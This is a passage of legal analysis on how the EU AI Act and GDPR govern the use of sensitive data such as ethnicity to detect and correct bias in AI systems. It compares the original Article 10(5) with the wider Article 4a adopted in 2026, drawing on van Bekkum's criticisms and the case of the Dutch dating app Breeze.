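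*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) is more optimistic. It finds it reasonable to assume that a company may legally use data on ethnic origin to correct bias if it meets the six conditions and its other obligations under the GDPR. If the company also used the data for something else, it would break both the AI Act and the GDPR. This is compatible with van Bekkum's analysis, but it assumes that the company has already passed the test he considers difficult. Holstege and colleagues are more cautious, calling Article 10(5) only a "potential exception". They see the uncertainty about how the two laws fit together as a reason to develop tests that need no data on ethnicity.

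### From legitimate interest to legal obligation

A provider that met all the conditions would still have needed a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. In 2023, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered legitimate interest the most plausible basis for private organisations. Two years later, van Bekkum preferred legal obligation, which permits processing necessary to comply with the law.

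The legal basis changes because Article 10(2) of the AI Act obliges providers to examine their data sets for bias. They no longer have to show that their own interest in doing so outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Banks already rely on legal obligation when they use customer data to detect fraud.

The choice of legal basis also affects the quality of the test. People can object to processing based on legitimate interest, and if too many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative. They cannot object under the GDPR when the basis is a legal obligation. Van Bekkum also considers the basis for tasks in the public interest, but doubts that private companies can use it.

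His argument has one possible weakness, though it does not seem serious. Article 10(2) requires providers to look for bias but does not mention sensitive data, and Article 10(5) permitted their use but did not require it. A provider could therefore invoke the legal obligation only if it could not fulfil its duty without sensitive data, but it already had to show this under the strict necessity test.

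### Systems and organisations outside the exception

The exception covered only high-risk AI systems. These include safety-related products under certain EU laws, and systems used in eight areas, such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The software also had to count as an AI system, which depends mainly on whether it can infer how to produce its outputs. Van Bekkum thinks this excludes most systems that merely apply rules written by people, although the boundary is vague. DUO's risk profile was a fixed rule of this kind, so the exception might not have covered it.

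His first main criticism is that only providers could use the exception. Deployers, the parties that use an AI system in their work, could not, although discrimination depends heavily on where and how they use the system. Suppose a Greek company develops a recruitment system and rents it to a Dutch employer. The developer may know little about job applicants in the Netherlands, and even the meaning of "ethnicity" differs between countries. The employer knows its applicants better but could not use the exception, and condition (d) prohibited the developer from sharing sensitive data with it.

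The developer might also struggle to get the data, because the applicants deal only with the employer. If the employer asked them about their ethnicity to help the developer, it would probably be using sensitive data without an exception that allows it to. Van Bekkum criticises the AI Act for not requiring deployers to cooperate with providers on removing discriminatory effects.

The problem does not arise when an organisation develops its own system, because it is then both provider and deployer. A deployer also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, but the AI Act does not define "substantially". Van Bekkum gives the example of a small insurer that adapts a large company's AI system to its own customers. He considers it unclear whether the insurer would have become a provider and so been able to use the exception.

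### Biases outside the exception

Van Bekkum also criticises the exception for covering only bias in the training, validation and testing data. Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated* that bias can also come from design decisions in the algorithm or from unequal power in society. On van Bekkum's reading, a provider could not use sensitive data to look for bias in the model itself or bias that appears when somebody uses the system in a new context.

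Under this reading, the company in the earlier example of the fifty application letters could check its records of past hiring decisions for bias against applicants with an immigrant background. But it could not compare how often the finished system selects applicants from each group, which is the most direct test for discrimination.

The text also allows a broader reading. Article 10(5) referred to bias "in relation to the high-risk AI systems", not just in relation to data sets. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* accordingly gives comparing a model's accuracy across ethnic groups as an example of a permitted purpose. Testing data exist to be run through the system, so it would be odd if a provider could examine the data for bias but had to ignore bias in the system's output. The broader reading seems better for tests during development. It does not extend to tests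 after the system's release, since the lawmakers had deliberately dropped monitoring.

The final criticism is that Article 10 does not specify which biases providers must remove, or how. The AI Act does not define "bias". Van Bekkum notes that the word could cover both a calculation error that changes an election result and a data set with too many men. Meding uses a 2021 European Commission definition of bias as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes, but this leaves open what is unfair.

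Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum doubted that lawmakers wanted the exception to cover every possible bias. They thought, for instance, that it was probably not meant for data on trade union membership, except in very specific employment contexts. They asked regulators for guidance.

Even a provider that knows which groups to compare has to choose a measure of fairness, and Meding points out that some measures are mathematically incompatible. Suppose that 20% of borrowers in group A and 10% in group B would not repay a loan. In both groups, a bank's system flags 60% of the people who would not repay and 10% of those who would, so its error rates are equal. Out of 1,000 people in group A, it correctly flags 120 and wrongly flags 80. Out of 1,000 in group B, it correctly flags 60 and wrongly flags 90. A flag is right 60% of the time in group A but only 40% of the time in group B. The bank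 cannot equalise both measures unless its predictions are perfect or the two groups repay at the same rate. A provider can exploit this by choosing whichever measure makes its system look fair.

Van Bekkum sees some merit in a general duty, because the right approach depends on the context. But he worries that smaller providers in particular will not know what to do, and hopes for guidance from regulators or a technical standard. The Commission has asked the European standards organisations for a standard that includes procedures for detecting bias and proxy discrimination. However, Davenport, who leads a working group on the committee that drafts these standards, notes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that Article 10(5) was "not being standardised currently". A standard could clarify how to look for bias without clarifying when a provider strictly needs sensitive data to do so.

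### The dating app Breeze

Breeze is a Dutch dating app that shows its users a handful of profiles a day. In a company survey, some users complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity. Breeze suspected its algorithm was the cause and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's non-discrimination authority, whether it was allowed to change the algorithm. The Institute's decisions are advisory.

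De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024) analyse the case in *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*. The algorithm had no access to users' photos or ethnicity. It learned from their profile texts and likes, and prioritised profiles with a high "match percentage", the chance that two users like each other. According to Breeze, many people prefer partners of their own ethnicity, and most of its users were white. Non-white users would then have a lower match percentage, so the algorithm would show them less often.

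A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80% of users are white and 20% belong to one minority. Everyone likes 30% of the profiles from their own group and 20% of those from the other. The chance of a match is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% within a group and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% between groups. If the app shows profiles at random, the average match percentage is

- 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 4% = 8% for a white user;
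- 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 4% = 5% for a minority user.

Both groups have equally strong preferences, and the data are correct. The gap arises only because one group is larger, and it leads to a difference in exposure when the algorithm favours profiles with a high match percentage.

In September 2023, the Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions and found indirect discrimination. It concluded that Breeze was allowed, and even required, to adapt its algorithm. Breeze had also asked how far it could go to improve non-white users' chances. The Institute replied that measures to prevent discrimination do not count as positive discrimination, because they only make users' positions more equal.

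The decision is weaker evidence of illegal discrimination than it may seem. Neither Breeze nor the Institute measured how often the app showed each group or cited research on users' preferences. The Institute also did not examine whether Breeze had an objective justification. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have had one, if no other workable algorithm would match users equally well while harming non-white users less.

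The dating app Breeze could not measure the problem without ethnicity data and could not count on enough users consenting. Article 10(5) would not have helped, because dating apps are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems.

Adding dating apps to the list might not have been enough, because the data set in the calculation above contains no error to correct. If the groups were equally large, the average match percentage in the example would be 6.5% for everyone. Van Bekkum suggests that Breeze could advertise to attract more users from certain ethnic groups, or change how the algorithm shows users to each other, but he considers both remedies outside the scope of an exception for bias in data sets.

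It is also unclear what Breeze should aim for. The Institute held that users may have ethnic preferences but that the app may not amplify them, and it did not decide whether the app may reproduce them. Breeze could give all groups the same average exposure, but De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that this could lead to worse suggestions. They add that a group may get less exposure for a harmless reason, such as finding partners quickly and leaving the app. Breeze could instead compare only users who are equally active, but matching them on many more attributes would again make the groups too small.

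They also describe a partial remedy that needs no ethnicity data, based on a 2011 proposal by Pizzato and Silvestrini. Whenever the app shows user A to user B, it also shows B to A. Someone who sees ten profiles then appears to ten people, so popular users cannot take up everyone's attention. The method does not guarantee that unpopular users get any suggestions. Without ethnicity data, Breeze also could not check whether the change had helped its non-white users.

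### The reason for the narrow scope

Van Bekkum believes the lawmakers limited the exception on purpose. If providers could monitor bias throughout a system's life, they could use sensitive data continuously and might never have to delete it. Leaving out deployers also reduced the number of organisations that could hold such data.

These are good reasons for caution, but monitoring does not have to be continuous. A provider could test a new sample once a year and then delete it. This would detect bias that appears only after a system's release, for example because different people start applying, without creating a permanent register. Lawmakers could have allowed such tests with nearly the same safeguards.

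Van Bekkum nevertheless thinks the EU deserves applause for the exception, which he calls one of the first attempts by any legislator to balance data protection and non-discrimination when de-biasing AI. The exception was useful mainly to organisations that wanted to test their data sets while developing a system, and much less useful to companies that rent out AI as a service.

He also suggests that developers could perhaps have prevented many past AI scandals if they had been able to use sensitive data to examine their data sets. This may be true of systems that learn from biased decisions, such as Amazon's abandoned recruitment system. However, gender is not sensitive data under the GDPR, so the ban would not have stopped Amazon from testing for gender bias. The suggestion is less convincing for DUO, where the profile had no training data and most of the disparity came from staff who selected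 students by hand.

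## Article 4a: the wider exception adopted in 2026

The European Union deleted Article 10(5) on 27 July 2026, six days before it was due to apply, so no provider could ever rely on it. Its replacement, Article 4a, keeps the old exception for providers of high-risk AI systems and adds a second one, on the same six conditions, for deployers and for AI systems that are not high-risk. The change is part of the AI Omnibus, a regulation that amends the AI Act to make compliance easier and postpones some of its rules.

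### From the proposal to the final text

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presents Article 4a as making it easier for organisations to comply with data protection law when they look for bias.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the amendments. It described them as technical and did not expect them to change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights. That may be true of the amendments that simplify paperwork for small companies, but it is hard to accept for Article 4a. An employer that was not allowed to record applicants' ethnicity before may now be allowed to, which affects the applicants' right to data protection even if it also protects them from discrimination.

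The preamble to the final regulation contains a better argument, which is that bias can come from how a deployer uses a system and that systems outside the high-risk list can also do harm. The lawmakers give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could in effect shut certain groups out of public services.

The Commission's draft would also have weakened the necessity test. It replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else.

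The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to this in January 2026. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported a wider exception in principle. They reasoned that using sensitive data creates risks for the people in the test, but undetected bias may create a wider risk for everyone the system later assesses. They added that no list of high-risk systems can be complete.

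But they wanted a tighter text. They asked lawmakers to

- restore strict necessity for all providers and deployers;
- allow the use of sensitive data outside high-risk systems only if the bias could have sufficiently serious effects;
- give examples of such systems in the preamble;
- make clear whether the new parties would have a duty to look for bias or only permission to do so.

The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Parliament proposed stricter conditions for using sensitive data, in line with the joint opinion, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq. It then negotiated with the Council, which represents the member states. A second Mondaq article, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reports that a disagreement over the AI Act's list of product safety laws delayed the deal, which observers had expected in late April.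 Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026) and the Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July.

The authorities got most of what they asked for. The "strictly necessary" standard now applies to both parts of Article 4a, including the extension to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The lawmakers also stated that the extension creates no duty to look for bias. The only examples they gave were the permit tools. They did not add a separate threshold for serious effects, so a bias with a fairly small effect on a fundamental right could still qualify if the organisation passes the necessity test.

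Restoring the word "strictly" may have made less difference than it seems. The EU's Court of Justice already applies a strict necessity test when a law limits the right to data protection, and it might have done so here even without the word. But few companies would have known this, and many would probably have taken "necessary" to mean "useful".

### The old and new texts compared

| | Article 10(5) (2024) | Article 4a(1) (2026) | Article 4a(2) (2026) |
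|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data | Providers | Providers | Providers and deployers |
| For which systems | High-risk AI systems | High-risk AI systems | Providers: all other AI systems and models. Deployers: these and high-risk AI systems |
| For which biases | Those that Article 10(2) requires providers to look for | The same | Those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination |
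| Necessity test | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Safeguards | Six conditions | The same six | The same six |
| Duty to look for bias | Yes, under Article 10(2) | Yes, but only from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |

For providers of high-risk systems, the permission itself has hardly changed. The real change is in Article 4a(2).

The wider exception still covers only AI systems and models, so it might not have helped DUO test its rule-based risk profile. The same applies to any permit tool that only adds up points from a fixed table.

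Equality bodies, researchers and outside auditors gain little, because they are usually neither providers nor deployers of the system they want to test. Under condition (d), the organisation cannot give them individual records either. They still need an arrangement like the one in the DUO audit.

### Van Bekkum's three criticisms

Van Bekkum's first criticism of the old exception was that it excluded deployers. Article 4a(2) now includes them. In the kind of case he describes, a Dutch employer that rents a recruitment system from a Greek developer can now use data on its applicants' ethnicity to test the system, if it meets the conditions.

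The employer may still struggle to act on the result, because it cannot retrain a system it does not control and is not allowed to send the applicants' records to the developer. Article 4a also does not require the employer to help the developer. The employer can change the score an applicant needs, have staff review rejections or stop using the system.

Small employers would also struggle to collect enough data. Detecting the gap in the earlier hiring example requires about 220 people from each group, so an employer with 60 applicants a year from each group would need nearly four years. Keeping ethnicity data for that long would be hard to justify as strictly necessary, and condition (d) prevents employers from pooling their records.

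They could perhaps pool totals instead. Each employer would count how many applicants from each group the system had accepted and rejected, delete the records and send only the counts to the developer. If the groups are large enough that nobody can recognise an individual, the counts are anonymous and condition (d) does not apply. Four employers of this size could then detect the gap within a year. The developer could not tell from the totals which attribute acts as a proxy, but it would know that it needs to investigate.

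The second criticism was that the exception covered only bias in the training, validation and testing data. Article 4a(2) covers possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and does not mention data sets. The quoted words describe a feedback loop. For example, if a permit tool sends inspectors mostly to one neighbourhood, they will find most violations there, and a system that learns from their findings will rate the neighbourhood as even riskier. Such a bias develops while the system is in use, so an organisation can hardly detect it without testing after release.

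The old limit may persist for providers of high-risk systems, because Article 4a(1) still refers to the duties in Article 10(2), which concern data sets. On van Bekkum's narrow reading, a developer of recruitment software could not use ethnicity data to test the finished system, but an employer renting that software could. A company that builds its own recruitment system is both provider and deployer, so it could choose the more permissive paragraph. Lawmakers had no obvious reason to want this, which strengthens the case for the broader reading of paragraph 1, under which providers can test a system's output as well as its data sets.

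The third criticism, that the law does not specify which biases to remove or how, remains almost entirely valid. The AI Act still does not define "bias", and Article 4a does not help an organisation choose between incompatible measures of fairness. The list of effects excludes some harmless statistical errors but does not settle the difficult cases.

The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, which may help. The EDPB and EDPS announced them for 2026. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. These would have covered the exception when it was in Article 10(5), but it is now in Article 4a, outside that range.

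### Could Breeze use the exception?

Unlike Article 10(5), Article 4a(2) is not limited to high-risk systems, so the dating app Breeze is no longer excluded on that ground. Breeze's algorithm learns from data, so it very probably counts as an AI system, and Breeze both develops and uses it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the algorithm led to indirect discrimination, an effect that Article 4a(2) covers. The app also has a feedback loop, since users can only like the profiles it shows them.

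Breeze would still have to show that it strictly needs data on ethnicity. A regulator could ask why it did not first try a method that doesn't use this data, but Breeze could reply that it needs ethnicity data on at least a sample of users to check whether that method works.

The duty to delete the data makes correcting the algorithm harder than testing it. If Breeze gave each non-white user a boost, it would need to know every user's ethnicity for as long as the app runs. A general change to the algorithm would avoid this. In the earlier example, the average match percentage was 8% for white users and 5% for minority users. If the app shows profiles in proportion to these percentages, white users appear 1.6 times as often as minority users. If Breeze instead picks half of all suggestions at random, the ratio falls to about 1.24. Breeze would need ethnicity data only to measure the effect.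 It could then delete its sample and draw a new one a year later.

The drawback is that half of the suggestions no longer depend on how likely two people are to match. Article 4a does not specify how much quality Breeze should sacrifice for a smaller gap.

### The legal basis for parties without a duty

In the preamble, the lawmakers call Article 4a a "legal basis", which is confusing, because it only lifts the ban on using sensitive data. An organisation still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

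Organisations relying on Article 4a(2) cannot use legal obligation as their legal basis, as van Bekkum preferred for providers of high-risk systems, because the provision expressly creates no duty to look for bias. An employer or insurer could argue that the ban on discrimination itself obliges it to test its systems, but this argument seems weak because the ban does not prescribe a test.

For private organisations such as Breeze, legitimate interest is therefore the most plausible legal basis, although people can then object to the use of their data. When an organisation weighs its interest against those of the people concerned, the public interest in preventing discrimination should count in the organisation's favour.

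Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when they perform their tasks. A municipality that tests a permit tool for bias would normally have to rely on its public task, which needs a basis in EU or national law. Article 4a may determine whether the municipality can use sensitive data but leave open whether such testing is part of its task.

### What the delay means for the duty to look for bias

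The AI Omnibus also postpones the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 10(2). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to safety-related products. The lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The exception is not delayed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the text, shows that lawmakers put it in the first chapter of the AI Act, which already applies. If they had left it in Article 10, it would have been postponed together with the duty. According to the preamble, lawmakers wanted providers to be able to start testing lawfully before the duty begins.

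Until December 2027 at the earliest, providers of high-risk systems are in much the same position as Breeze. They may look for bias but do not have to, so they can hardly rely on legal obligation as a basis for processing data. Van Bekkum's argument for that basis was sound for the law he was analysing, but it will not work before then.

Some systems may be exempt from the duty for much longer. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the new dates, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A recruitment system that a company starts selling in 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without its provider having to examine the training data for bias.

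This transitional rule probably does not prevent operators of older high-risk systems from using the exception, but its wording leaves some doubt. Read literally, it exempts them from the whole AI Act, including Article 4a. In the preamble, however, the lawmakers describe the rule as a grace period that spares companies additional obligations, and Article 4a grants a permission. An employer that wants to test an older recruitment system would still benefit from a clear statement by a regulator.

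### Objections to the wider exception

The data protection authorities criticised Article 4a more mildly than other parts of the AI Omnibus. They opposed the Commission's plans to drop the registration of certain systems that providers consider not to be high-risk and to release companies from the duty to train their staff in AI. They were also concerned about the delay of the high-risk rules. The lawmakers kept a simplified registration and a softer training duty, but adopted the delay. Someone can consistently support Article 4a and regret that the delay makes the duty to look for bias start so late.

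Before the AI Omnibus, Balayn and Gürses warned that de-biasing could serve as a pretext for surveillance. This is civil society's main objection to the exception itself, and it has become stronger because any organisation that uses AI professionally can now try to invoke the exception.

The six conditions are the same for all of them, but supervision differs. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider of a high-risk system will have to document how it meets them. An online shop that uses an AI system to set prices has no comparable duty, though it must record why it strictly needed the data and, under the GDPR, carry out an impact assessment if it uses sensitive data on a large scale. A regulator will usually see these documents only if it asks for them. The EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising the use of personal data under Article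 4a. Whether the exception leads to abuse will depend largely on how often these authorities check.

A duty to notify the regulator before using Article 4a(2) would have been a modest way to reduce this risk. The regulator would have known where to look, and all legitimate tests could still have gone ahead.

### Van Bekkum's closing chapter

In his dissertation, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, defended in May 2026, Van Bekkum still assesses Article 10(5), not its replacement. He concludes that the exception "does not seem promising for insurers". Among insurance systems, only those for life and health insurance count as high-risk, and insurers that rent their AI could not use the exception. According to figures he cites from the EU's insurance supervisor, about 34% of European insurers' AI comes from third parties.

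Article 4a(2) removes both obstacles. A car insurer that rents a pricing system could now test whether its prices disadvantage an ethnic group. The exception does not address what van Bekkum calls unfair differentiation, meaning legal distinctions that feel unfair. For example, some Dutch car insurers charged people at number 11A a different price from their neighbours at 11B. An insurer can study how house numbers affect prices without sensitive data, but neither non-discrimination law nor Article 10 of the AI Act generally obliges it to change the prices.

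Van Bekkum writes that he "cannot decide" whether an exception is justified at all. He considers the risks of discrimination serious but, as before, leaves the choice to democratic politics. The EU has now made that choice without an impact assessment, which would have compared the options.

His advice to lawmakers still applies to the new text. He wants them to specify which biases are harmful enough that insurers may collect sensitive data to correct them, or at least to provide guidance. He also thinks insurance needs its own rules, because people judge the same attribute differently in different sectors. A postal code may be a reasonable factor in energy prices if delivery costs vary by region, but may seem irrelevant to car insurance prices. Article 4a instead uses the same text for every sector.

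### The separate proposal to amend the GDPR

The AI Omnibus did not amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed GDPR amendments in a second omnibus, which follows a separate legislative procedure. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes Article 4a from two proposed GDPR provisions on AI.

The first, Article 9(2)(k), would add an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI. The proposal, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, would require organisations to take measures "to avoid the collection" of such data. The exception is thus meant for sensitive data that end up in a training set unintentionally, for example when a company collects text from millions of web pages. It would not help an employer that deliberately asks applicants about their ethnicity, for which Article 4a would remain the relevant exception.

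The other provision, Article 88c, would confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI systems. This could matter more for de-biasing, because Breeze and other parties without a duty to look for bias could rely on that basis with more confidence. They would still have to meet all the conditions of Article 4a.
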